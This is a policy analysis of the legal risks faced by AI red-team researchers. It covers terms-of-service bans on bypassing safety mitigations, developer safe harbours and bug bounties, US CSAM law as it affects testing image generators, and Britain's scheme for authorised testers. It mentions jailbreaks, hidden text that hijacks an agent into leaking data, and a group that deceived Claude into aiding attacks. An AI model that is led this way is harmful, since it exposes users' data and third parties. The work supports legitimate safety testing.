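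It is not clear whether anyone filed an AI petition. The Copyright Office has sorted the requests for new and expanded exemptions into ten classes, including the disputed one on medical devices, but its public summary of the proceeding does not list them all. The notice of proposed rulemaking of 28 October is the document to check. In April, the code-hosting company GitHub asked developers which Section 1201 problems they wanted it to raise, which shows some interest in the review but not that anyone filed a petition about AI.

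Supporters of the ten proposals must submit their legal arguments and evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. If the proposals include an AI research exemption, its supporters will need better evidence of harm from Section 1201 than the 2024 record contained. Examples of suspended accounts and blocked prompts would likely draw the same response as in 2024. Testimony from a researcher who had to abandon a bias test because the model was encrypted on a device they owned would be much stronger. If nobody petitioned for an AI research exemption, the next regular review could not produce one until about October 2030, though Congress could change the law sooner.

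## What a developer can permit, and what its promise not to sue is worth

The Copyright Office turned AI researchers down in 2024 because it thought their difficulties came mostly from the companies that run the platforms. Those companies can remove many of the difficulties. A developer that bans jailbreaks in its terms of service can make an exception for testers, authorise them to use its computers and promise not to sue them. But it cannot waive anyone else's rights or permit a crime against the public.

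### What a tester risks by breaking the terms

Anyone who opens an account agrees to the provider's terms of service, which are a contract. A separate usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product, and breaking it normally breaks the contract too. Usage policies prohibit much more than the criminal law does. Longpre and colleagues explain that these policies generally prohibit prompts that draw out a range of undesirable answers, including many that are legal.

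Without exceptions, OpenAI's terms would prohibit most red teaming of ChatGPT. They forbid customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", get round rate limits or extract output automatically. A jailbreak bypasses safety mitigations, and a script that sends thousands of prompts and records the answers probably counts as automatic extraction. The business agreement OpenAI was using in June 2025 also banned bypassing safety mitigations, so having a corporate account does not help.

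The most likely penalty is a suspended account. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. Its *Transparency and content moderation* says the company can also respond more mildly, for example with a warning, and that it considers how serious a violation was and whether the user has committed others. Past violations count against testers, who have to repeat an attack to find out how reliably it works.

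By early 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney did so most often, and they said OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check these cases, except that of the artist who investigated Midjourney publicly. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

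A permanent loss of access does more damage, since researchers often need the same account for unrelated work. Fear of this seems to affect what they test. In informal discussions, researchers described choosing milder attacks, studying text instead of more provocative images, and sharing results only with close contacts. Many preferred Meta's Llama models because they could download them and run them on their own machines, where nobody could cut off their access. The discussions left out anyone the risk had deterred from doing the research at all, so they may understate the problem.

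A contract claim is the least likely of the three. A company that sues for breach of contract normally has to prove a loss to recover much money, and a rude answer in a tester's own chat costs it almost nothing. It could ask a court to order the tester to stop, but closing the account is quicker and cheaper. Midjourney still warned users in its December 2023 terms that if their knowing copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's Llama 2 licence ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in intellectual property litigation. Both terms were about copyright, so they would worry someone testing for memorised images or text more than someone testing for bomb instructions.

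### What seven developers offered in 2024

Most later proposals start from the 2024 comparison by Longpre and colleagues, who read the policies of seven developers. They recorded, among other things, whether each developer protected testers from legal action and whether a user could appeal against a penalty.

| Developer | Legal protection for testers, early 2024 | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|
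| OpenAI | Security research and some academic research on model safety | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at the company's sole discretion | None found |
| Meta | Security research only, at the company's sole discretion | None found |
| Cohere | Adversarial attacks allowed if the tester reported the results; no explicit legal promise | None found |
| Google | None found | None found |
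| Inflection | None found | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | Yes |

Companies often revise their terms, so the table is a record of early 2024 and no guide to what Google or Meta promises today.

Most of the protection covered only traditional security problems, such as getting into somebody else's account, and left out jailbreaks, hate speech and abusive images. Longpre and colleagues pointed out that Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A promise on those terms is worth little in a dispute, because the company that wants to sue also decides whether the promise applies.

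OpenAI broadened its safe harbour in response to an early draft of the paper, adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This is some evidence that public criticism can change these policies, though OpenAI is the only one of the seven developers known to have responded this way.

### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments, because a company that never sues anyone can still end a project by closing an account.

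Under the **legal safe harbour**, the company would promise not to threaten or bring legal action against good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, waive conflicting terms of service and make no claim under Section 1201. The protection would cover any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, and the company would not be the final judge of good faith. In return, researchers would stay within scope, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and stop and report if they came across other people's data.

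The **technical safe harbour** deals with account suspensions. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it penalised by mistake. It would not restrict research merely because the findings might hurt its interests. Researchers could appeal through a transparent process, ideally with an independent reviewer and a time limit of about 30 days.

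The proposal's model commitments do not require the company to cover a researcher's losses, although the abstract uses the word "indemnifying", which usually means that. If a third party sued the researcher, the company would only have to make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The researcher would still have to pay for a lawyer.

In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the case to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They argued that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet research on AI safety. In 2025, Longpre and a larger group published a longer paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on what happens after a tester finds a flaw. It called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a way to pass a report to every company it affects. The last proposal matters because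 a jailbreak written for one company's model often works on another's. A safe harbour from the first company does not protect a researcher who tests the second company's model for the same flaw.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer now

OpenAI's safe harbour covers jailbreak research, although its security bounty does not pay for it. Under the rules in force in November 2025, OpenAI authorised testing that complied with its policy and gave that policy precedence over any conflicting agreement. This should lift the ban on bypassing safety mitigations for testers who follow the policy.

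OpenAI's rules call jailbreaks "strictly out of scope" and tell researchers to test only systems that are in scope. Yet OpenAI also promises safe harbour protection for "model issues research", and asks researchers to report such issues through a separate form. The sensible reading is that a jailbreak earns no reward but the researcher is still protected. Anyone planning a large project should ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing.

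Publication is a bigger obstacle. Researchers must keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release. The team aims to do so within 90 days of receiving the report but does not commit to a deadline. If the team never gives permission, the researcher has to choose between staying silent and giving up the safe harbour. Under the 2024 proposal, confidentiality would normally have ended after an agreed period, usually also 90 days, whether or not the company was ready.

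OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty in March for safety problems that are not ordinary security bugs. It covers, for example, hidden text that takes over a person's AI agent and makes it leak their data, if the attack works at least half the time. This programme also excludes jailbreaks. Testers who attack the connections between a model and outside tools must comply with the terms of any third party involved, because OpenAI cannot waive them.

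OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in its most sensitive area, but only if they come from people it has approved. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it would pay $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak" that defeated its biosafety challenge. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July 2026, and after that only GPT-5.6 was in scope, so someone who repeated an earlier attack on GPT-5.5 in August was outside the programme.

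Anthropic's disclosure policy is closer to a traditional security policy. As quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, it covers testing of information systems "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, and researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that one exists. That standard suits a flaw that lets one customer read another's files, but is poorly suited to a study that needs hundreds of prompts to measure how often a model gives harmful advice. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but expects them to coordinate the timing with the company.

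| Terms | Date | Jailbreaks and harmful outputs | Who may test | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | November 2025 | Safe harbour, but normally no reward | Anyone who follows the rules | After OpenAI authorises it |
| OpenAI safety bounty | March 2026 | Jailbreaks out of scope; some attacks on AI agents included | Researchers apply through the public programme | Not covered in the announcement |
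| OpenAI biosafety bounty | July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | Approved applicants | Subject to a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic disclosure policy | Early 2026 | Written for reportable vulnerabilities in information systems | Third-party researchers acting in good faith | Timing coordinated with Anthropic |
| HackerOne template | January 2026 | Covered, including unintended outcomes | Anyone acting in good faith on the adopter's systems | No rule in the template |

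### HackerOne's template, clause by clause

HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January as a standard text for its customers. A company that adopts it makes the promises in its own name. How much a tester can rely on this short template depends on its details.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* begins by having the adopter declare good-faith AI research to be "authorized activity". Its definition of such research covers testing, evaluating, investigating or correcting "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". This is broader than the Justice Department's definition in two ways. An unintended outcome does not have to be a security flaw, and the statement omits the Justice Department's "solely", so researchers do not risk losing protection because they also hope to publish a paper.

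The researcher must still work in a way designed to avoid harm, and the results must mainly serve to make the system safer or more secure, or to protect "those who use such AI system". That last phrase might not cover some bias research. If an employer uses a model to sort job applications, the user is the employer, not the applicants whom the model marks down. A researcher could argue that a discriminatory system is unsafe in itself, but the template would protect the researcher more clearly if it also mentioned people whom the system affects.

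The second promise is a limited waiver, in which the adopter exempts good-faith research from any terms of service or usage policies that would interfere with it. This removes the main ground for a contract claim. It should also make it harder to justify suspending an account over a jailbreak, since the tester has not broken a rule that applies to them. But the template does not expressly forbid suspension or provide an appeal, so it offers what the 2024 proposal calls a legal safe harbour but not a technical one.

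Next, the adopter promises not to bring legal action against the researcher or report them, even if they bypassed technological measures that protect the system. The mention of technological measures addresses a possible Section 1201 claim. GitHub's safe harbour for its own bug bounty is more specific. GitHub promises not to notify law enforcement about good-faith violations and not to share a researcher's identifying information with a third party without written permission. However, no company can promise to ignore a legal duty to report, and a court can order it to hand over its records.

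The fourth promise applies if someone else sues the researcher. If the researcher asks, the adopter will take steps to make known that the work was good-faith research, to the extent that it has the information. HackerOne described this as "supporting researchers" in its launch announcement, which overstates what the clause offers. Like IBM's similar promise, the clause may produce useful evidence but does not cover legal costs.

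This applies only to systems that the adopter owns or controls. The template expressly excludes third-party AI systems and states that it does not bind third parties. It also protects only research that the tester has "reported to us while this program is active". Someone who tests a model for a month, finds nothing and files no report may therefore have no protection for that work. Testers can avoid this by reporting negative results too, before the programme closes.

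The template gives three examples of conduct that may not count as good faith:

- withholding findings until the company pays
- doing unnecessary damage or copying out sensitive data
- reverse engineering or duplicating the system to build a competing product

The third example would probably exclude the kind of conduct that OpenEvidence alleged against its rivals.

In a separate explanation, HackerOne argues that a company should not withdraw protection retroactively or decide by itself whether research was in good faith. If the two sides disagree about good faith, HackerOne says they should look to best practices and standards. These principles address the main criticism of the Meta and Anthropic policies in 2024, but they are in the guidance, not the template. A tester who needs them should ask the adopter to include them in the programme's rules.

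HackerOne enables its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but customers must enable the AI safe harbour themselves. Enabling it does not widen the programme's scope, so a company could display the badge with only its website, and not its chatbot, in scope. Being a HackerOne customer does not show that a company has adopted the AI safe harbour. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among the organisations that trust HackerOne, but does not list Anthropic or anyone else as an adopter.

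### What the promise does in court

The promise has most force against the company that made it. If the company sues for breach of contract, the tester can cite the waiver, and if it sues over unauthorised access, they can cite the authorisation. A tester who accepted a programme's rules and submitted a report may have a binding contract. Even without one, common-law courts can stop a company from going back on a promise that somebody reasonably relied on, under the doctrine of promissory estoppel. The main dispute would then be whether the tester met the promise's conditions, and their plan and logs would be the main evidence.

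A company can usually withdraw permission for future testing. Once it tells a tester to stop, further prompts are outside the authorisation, and the Justice Department treats a clear written notice as ending it. Withdrawal should not turn an earlier test into a trespass, because the access was authorised when it happened. Testers should therefore save a dated copy of the policy before they begin.

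A developer's promise not to sue does not bind prosecutors, but a published policy from the system's owner is strong evidence against a charge of unauthorised access in both the United States and Britain. The policy does not have this effect where consent is irrelevant to the offence. For example, the developer's permission does not change what section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act forbids, though it may help to show a reasonable excuse. Longpre and colleagues accept that companies can offer protection only from civil liability, and recommend that governments provide safe harbours for testing illegal content.

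Other people also keep their own right to sue. Suppose a tester gets an image generator to produce a sexual picture of a real actor, and somebody leaks the test report. The actor never agreed to the test and can sue whoever the law makes responsible. A newspaper whose articles appear in a model's output is in a similar position, and so is the owner of a server that an AI agent breaks into.

A well-drafted safe harbour therefore removes most of the legal risk for the researcher in test A, who jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account. In test B, where someone gets past an image model's filter, it may protect them from a lawsuit by the developer, but not from prosecution for an illegal image.

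### Would a broad promise shelter abusers?

Companies have reason to fear that anyone caught extracting dangerous material will claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what the person did, judged afterwards. Someone who broke the law, harmed other users or failed to report what they found would not be protected. They rely on an earlier proposal for social media research, which argued that such a safe harbour would not enable more malicious use than having none.

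This is convincing for the promise not to sue. The company can still sue anyone who breaks the conditions, and a serious criminal is unlikely to be much afraid of a civil claim from a chatbot provider. GTG-1002, the group that told Claude it was doing defensive testing, could not have relied on such a promise, because Anthropic had no power to authorise attacks on other organisations.

The argument is weaker for the promise not to suspend, because a suspension stops someone immediately and a later review does not. If a company hesitates to close the account of a supposed researcher who is really collecting instructions for making a pathogen, it cannot take the instructions back after it finds out.

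Longpre and colleagues try to deal with this through pre-registration. Researchers would give the company their names, account key, affiliation, topics and timetable before they started. If the company's systems flagged an unregistered account, it could suspend it. If the account was registered, the company would check whether the violations matched the research plan. It could still suspend the account if it had concerns, as long as it contacted the researcher's supervisor or organisation and explained why. That would catch many impostors, since they would have to register their false claim before the abuse began.

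It would also make protection depend partly on who the tester is, because the review considers whether the account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution. An independent artist like the one Midjourney suspended might not meet that criterion, even though that case helped to inspire the proposal. The paper acknowledges that the counterarguments need more study and the trade-offs need better evidence.

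OpenAI's programmes suggest another approach, varying the conditions with the danger of the output. Its safe harbour for research on model issues is open to anyone who follows the rules, while its bounty for biological jailbreaks is open only to approved applicants. This is reasonable, because a racist joke in a test log does far less harm than a working recipe for a pathogen. But the public may learn least about the most serious flaws, because the non-disclosure agreement may leave OpenAI to decide whether anyone else hears when an approved tester defeats the biosafety challenge, which can earn the tester $50,000.

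## Testing for child sexual abuse images under United States law

OpenAI can pay approved outsiders to defeat its biological safeguards because receiving the model's answer is not generally a crime. No company can run the same contest for child sexual abuse material, because a successful test is usually a federal offence. Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that federal law does not protect companies or researchers who want to run such a test.

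### What federal law forbids

The main offences are in two sections of title 18 of the US Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Section 2252A deals with "child pornography", the older term that federal statutes still use. The definition in section 2256 includes pictures of real abuse, computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable from" them, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. Section 1466A, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers obscene depictions of any kind, including drawings, whether or not the child exists.

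| What the tester does | Section | Prison term without a relevant earlier conviction | Defence for fewer than three images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an obscene image | 1466A(a) | 5 to 20 years | No |
| Receives an image or sends it to someone | 2252A(a)(2); 1466A(a) if obscene | 5 to 20 years | No |
| Keeps an image | 2252A(a)(5); 1466A(b) if obscene | Up to 10 years, or 20 if the child is under 12 or prepubescent | Yes |
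| Alters a picture of an identifiable child, intending to distribute it | 2252A(a)(7) | Up to 15 years | No |

An ordinary test could involve several of these offences. A tester who uses a hosted model receives the image from the provider's server, possesses it once they save it for the report, and distributes it if they send it to the safety team. Even if the tester had a good motive, a judge cannot normally go below the five-year minimum sentence for receiving or distributing.

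Both sections also punish attempts and conspiracies. A tester who asks for an illegal image to see whether the filter will stop it may therefore have committed an offence even if the filter works. The tester might say they hoped for a refusal, but a prosecutor could answer that the test was designed to get the image if the filter failed.

### Images of children who do not exist

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show a minor. Earlier cases had allowed bans on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) because making it harms the child in the picture, and the Court held that this reasoning did not apply where no real child was involved. Congress passed section 1466A the next year. Pfefferkorn (2024) writes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated images but not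 others, such as faked pornographic images of teenage girls.

Someone charged under section 2252A with receiving, distributing or possessing an image can defend themselves by showing that nobody used an actual minor to produce it. They must give notice of this defence at least 14 days before trial, and they cannot use it for an altered picture of an identifiable child.

The defence may not protect a tester whose model was trained on images of real children being abused. Stanford researchers found more than 3,000 entries of likely CSAM in LAION-5B, a huge collection of pictures that developers used to train many of the leading image generators, according to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). A prosecutor could argue that a model trained on such pictures uses real children to produce its output. It is far from clear that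 a court would accept this argument, but the court would be deciding the question at the tester's own criminal trial.

A tester who wins that argument may still be guilty under section 1466A, which has no equivalent defence. The prosecution would normally have to prove that the image was obscene, meaning that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. It would be worth arguing in court that the image has scientific value, but that argument is a poor basis for planning a test, because the law considers the work as a whole and a useful study does not obviously give scientific value to each image made for it.

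### The 2026 ruling on private possession

In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Judge Lee, 2026) that the government could not punish a man for possessing wholly synthetic obscene images at home. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual images of young children and sent some of them to a minor. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with transferring them to someone under sixteen. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

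The result depended on two older Supreme Court cases. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that a state cannot punish someone just for having obscene films in their own home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban possession of CSAM even at home, because the ban protected the children in the pictures. The government argued that synthetic images also endanger children, because abusers can use them for grooming and because they make it harder to prosecute people for images of real abuse. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected the same arguments in 2002. Two of the three judges added that they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court now that the technology has improved so much, according to the copy of the opinion in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

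This ruling helps testers very little. It concerns possession in a home, not in a company's office or on its cloud server. The government also conceded that it could not link Anderegg's images to any actual child, and a tester cannot count on the same concession. The production charge is proceeding, and the appeal did not decide whether it is constitutional. So a researcher in test B, who runs a downloaded image model at home, might have a constitutional right to keep an image and still have committed a crime by making it.

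Working offline would not take that researcher outside federal law either. Section 1466A requires a link to interstate commerce, and the prosecutors planned to prove one by showing that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Similar evidence would exist for most laptops and downloaded models.

Other courts have been less receptive to constitutional arguments. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld the use of section 1466A(a)(1) against a man whose anime images showed no real children, because the First Amendment does not protect obscene images of children, real or fictional. Seaton did not challenge the constitutionality of section 1466A(b), the possession offence at issue in Anderegg's appeal, so the two rulings do not directly conflict. But the Eighth Circuit had already rejected a general challenge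 to that offence in 2019.

### The defence for one or two images

Both sections give a defence to someone who had fewer than three images and dealt with them promptly and in good faith. The person must either take reasonable steps to destroy each image or report the matter to a law enforcement agency and give the agency access to the images. They must not keep a copy or let anyone other than law enforcement see one.

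This defence suits a tester whose model produces an illegal image in response to an innocent prompt. It applies only to possession, which makes it unsuitable for planned testing. A tester who set out to make the image can still be charged with producing or receiving it, even if they delete it within a minute.

The limit of two is also far too low for measuring how often a model fails, which may take hundreds of attempts. Some image generators return four pictures for each request, so a single request could exceed the limit. Nothing in the wording restarts the count after each deletion, though a tester might argue that they deleted each image before making the next and so never had more than two at once. The ban on letting anyone else see the image also prevents a colleague from checking the finding.

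### Why permission makes no difference

Neither section makes an exception for tests that the model's owner agreed to. An employment contract is not a defence either, and if a manager and an employee agree to make illegal images for a test, prosecutors could treat the agreement as a conspiracy. The accused need only have known what they were making or handling, so the journalist Lawrence Matthews could not use his research as a defence.

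A charity's mission gives it no more legal protection than a company has. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at the child-safety organisation Thorn, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if it could, "but we don't, because there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky.

Prosecutors may be reluctant to charge a developer's safety team, and neither Mithani nor the industry guidance discussed below mentions a case in which they have. But a company would be asking its staff to rely on that reluctance and risk at least five years in prison.

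### What a company must do when it finds an image

Online platforms must report apparent CSAM on their services to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) operates. The duty applies to both real and AI-generated images, as Pfefferkorn explains in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*. The Technology Coalition, an industry group that works on online child abuse, says in its guidance *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that the duty also applies to images produced in tests.

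A report from a red team can confuse the people who receive it, because it has no ordinary suspect and often no victim. If a test image is unmarked, investigators could end up looking for a child who does not exist. The Technology Coalition has written a standard template for telling NCMEC that an image came from a test. This should help, because Pfefferkorn and her colleague Shelby Grossman interviewed platforms and NCMEC staff and found that companies do not consistently label AI images.

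A company that deliberately produces CSAM in a test does not make the test lawful by reporting it, and the report gives the authorities evidence against the company. Section 2258B of title 18 gives providers limited protection for the handling needed to report and preserve such images, but not for producing them.

The law also does not require platforms to search for CSAM. A developer that tests its model for abuse images therefore takes all of these risks, while a less careful competitor can avoid them, and have nothing to report from testing, by never testing. The number of reports can also mislead the public. The Technology Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs from 1,000 attempts mean something very different from 500 out of ten million, and that a higher count may only show that a company has become better at finding problems.

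### How companies test instead

CivitAI, Meta and Microsoft are among the companies that committed in 2024 to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Few companies say publicly how they test. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but the company has not described the method in detail. The Technology Coalition advises companies to use lawful proxies where they cannot test directly, and to have legal and child-safety experts help decide which risks require proxies.

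One such proxy is Thorn's indirect test, in which testers infer that a model could combine children and pornography if it can depict each separately. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is studying the limits of this idea with an international team. In a preliminary experiment, they removed about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as pictures of children, and the model could still draw a child wearing glasses. This early result with a harmless subject is only weak evidence about abuse images, but it suggests that a developer cannot make a model safe just by removing most pictures of one component.

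A company can also run a text-only check by disconnecting the image generator and testing whether the rest of the product refuses a request. Both federal sections concern visual depictions, so a written answer does not violate them, although other obscenity laws can apply to text. Because the testers know that no picture can result, it would be hard to accuse them of trying to make one. However, the check does not show what the generator would produce if a request got through.

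Companies also use classifiers, programs that sort images into categories and can block an illegal one before it reaches the user. Some of the people Pfefferkorn and Grossman interviewed thought that existing classifiers detect AI-generated CSAM about as well as they detect the traditional kind, but others said that results vary between tools and get worse when the image is less realistic. Having a classifier inspect and delete test images would spare employees from seeing them, but somebody would still have set up a system knowing that it was meant to produce illegal images.

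Work that requires real examples has to go through another organisation. NCMEC is the only group the federal government has authorised to handle CSAM, according to Mithani. When one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the material. Rust-Smith said this slows the work because the team cannot simply change something, test it and try again.

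None of these substitutes can show how often the finished product fails or whether a repair has worked, though they can suggest that a model can produce abuse images or that one of its filters is weak. The Technology Coalition accepts that the legal limits restrict what testing can reveal but maintains that the results are still useful. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that red teamers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs" against people who don't accept such limits.

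### Proposals to change the law

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow safe harbour that would let AI companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She recommended this in 2025, and after the Grok scandal she called for immediate congressional hearings in her January 2026 *New York Times* article. According to Newser, she compared the delay with the treatment of cybersecurity researchers, whom the Justice Department protected only in 2022, after major Russian hacks.

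Pfefferkorn has also considered measures that would not need Congress. The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" saying that it will not prosecute responsible testers, much like its policy on hacking charges, or the president could issue an executive order. Both would be quicker than a statute, but a later administration could withdraw them, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office. A company could instead make a private agreement with the Justice Department, but Pfefferkorn says that this would not scale. It would probably also favour large companies with good lawyers.

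In its April 2026 blueprint, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI*, OpenAI asks states to protect good-faith safety research and red teaming, and asks federal policymakers to provide clear protection for "good-faith image-based red teaming" with the Justice Department. Two state attorneys general welcomed the document in its foreword, but neither mentioned the safe harbour.

The blueprint also recommends that states clarify that someone who deliberately prompts a model for CSAM commits an offence even if the model refuses. This is a reasonable way to catch offenders who keep probing a filter, but red teamers do the same thing. States that adopted the new offence without the safe harbour would leave testers worse off. The safe harbour also needs careful wording, because OpenAI says it should not shield "unlawful conduct". If making the image remains unlawful, a safe harbour with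 that exclusion may not cover tests that produce one, which is where testers most need protection.

Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM includes an exception for adversarial testing, but Mithani notes that such state exceptions give no protection from stricter federal laws. A tester in Arkansas could therefore still face federal charges for an image that the state exception covers. Forty-five states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025, so a tester who works with colleagues in other states may also have to consider those states' laws.

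The bills introduced in Congress in 2025 address other parts of the problem. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in July. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on screening training data for known CSAM, and give limited liability protection to companies that follow the guidance but accidentally collect illegal images. Screening could make models safer, though Redmiles's experiment suggests that cleaner data may not be enough. Senator Cornyn does not describe any protection in the bill for testing what a finished model can produce.

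The STOP CSAM Act, which had passed out of committee by August 2025, would require platforms to state in their reports whether an image was AI-generated, if that information was reasonably available. Platforms that knowingly left it out could face a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000. This requirement might improve the labelling of test images, but it would not make the testing legal.

In July 2026, six months after the Grok op-ed, the Technology Coalition was still asking policymakers for laws that would allow "clearly defined and robust safety testing", which is good evidence that companies had no federal safe harbour by then. Anyone planning a later test should check whether the current text of sections 2252A and 1466A contains an exception that covers both making and handling the images. Britain has opted instead for a power to name authorised testers.

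### Victims, leaks and impostors

The most serious objection to a safe harbour is that tests could harm real children. A model may have been trained on images of real abuse, and one platform employee told Pfefferkorn and Grossman that it is extremely difficult to tell whether an AI image is based on a real child. A tester could therefore reproduce a victim's likeness without knowing it. Section 2252A lets anyone aggrieved by an offence sue for damages, including punitive damages, so Congress would have to decide whether a victim could still sue over an authorised test.

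Congress could require testers to use only invented children. That would be a sensible condition for most tests, but such tests would not cover failures like Grok's, in which users started from photographs of real people. A company could test for that failure with photographs of consenting adults, but it would again have to guess whether the results apply to children.

A stolen test archive could also put new abuse images into circulation, and the record of which prompts worked would be useful to offenders even without the pictures. A safe harbour could require secure machines, strict access limits and quick deletion of the images. These conditions would reduce the risk but not remove it, and they would not protect the people who have to look at the images. One platform employee described AI-generated CSAM as "images out of nightmares", and more staff would probably see them if the law permitted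 testing.

Another concern is that offenders will pose as testers. Anderegg's résumé described a software engineer with a background in AI models, so he could have plausibly claimed to be one. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. This would exclude an outsider who invents a research project after being arrested, and it would have excluded Matthews, who was working freelance. It would also exclude honest independent researchers, but the limit is probably still justified here because the material is so harmful and a company can at least supervise its own staff.

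An employment contract does not prove good intentions, since an offender could take a testing job to get access to the images. The law would therefore need to protect particular tests that the company had approved and logged, rather than everything an employee did with the model. Pixel Envy complains that AI companies often send work they call red teaming to contractors in developing countries, and an American safe harbour could not protect those workers from prosecution in their own countries.

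Pfefferkorn says that some people in Congress also oppose a safe harbour because they see it as a favour to large technology companies that deserve punishment. Their anger is understandable after Grok, but Congress could protect a company's supervised tests and still punish it for releasing a model that it knew was unsafe.

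## Britain's power to name authorised testers

Britain's Parliament has given ministers the power to let chosen people test AI models for illegal sexual images without committing a crime. Pfefferkorn would like Congress to create some version of it. The British power protects nobody until ministers use it, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that they had.

### Why developers could not test directly

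In England and Wales, a legitimate reason can excuse keeping an indecent image of a child, but the Protection of Children Act 1978 gives no such defence for making one. Directly testing whether an image model can produce these images involves both making and keeping them.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explains to the House of Lords why ministers wanted the new power, accepts that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether an AI model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who have not consented. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked. "Legally blocked" best describes the position for CSAM. "Legal risk" is more accurate for extreme pornography, because someone who possesses it can argue that they had a legitimate reason.

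The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, described the problem more mildly in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). It worried that testers would commit an offence if they "inadvertently" created criminal images. But *Atkins* already helps testers who create such images by accident, so a new defence matters most to testers who create them deliberately.

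### What section 111 allows

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary or the Technology Secretary, to create defences by regulations, but it does not itself give anyone a defence. Both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft before the regulations can become law, and they normally have to accept or reject it as a whole.

The regulations can protect only people whom the Secretary of State has authorised, whereas the Belgian exemption for hacking covers anyone who meets its conditions on conduct. If two people ran the same careful test on the same model, the one without an authorisation under section 111 would still be committing a crime. In British legislation, "person" normally includes companies and other bodies as well as individuals, so ministers could authorise a developer, a charity, a university or a single researcher.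 The UK government says they could also authorise civil servants.

Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on who is authorised to make this material. An earlier version of the bill would have had ministers carry out the tests or name the testers in the regulations. The final version lets ministers authorise testers administratively, which makes it quicker to add or remove one.

The defence can cover only "technology testing activities", which must have one of two purposes. One is to investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, for example when a charity examines a model that offenders have been trading. The other is to test whether a technology could be used to create such material, as when a developer checks its own product before release. The definition includes anything done "in connection with" the testing, which should cover saving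 an image for a report or showing it to a colleague who checks the finding.

The definition of testing may not cover everything a safety team wants to do. Suppose a company generates a thousand illegal images to train a classifier that will block such images. A classifier detects images and does not create them, so the company would have to argue that this work was connected with testing the image generator. Section 111 does not let ministers widen the definition by regulations.

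The regulations may also set rules for the authorisations:

- They can attach conditions, either in the regulations or through decisions by the Secretary of State.
- They can allow the Secretary of State to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.
- They can provide for enforcement if a tester breaks a condition, including new criminal offences punishable only with a fine.
- They can charge fees to recover what the scheme costs to run.

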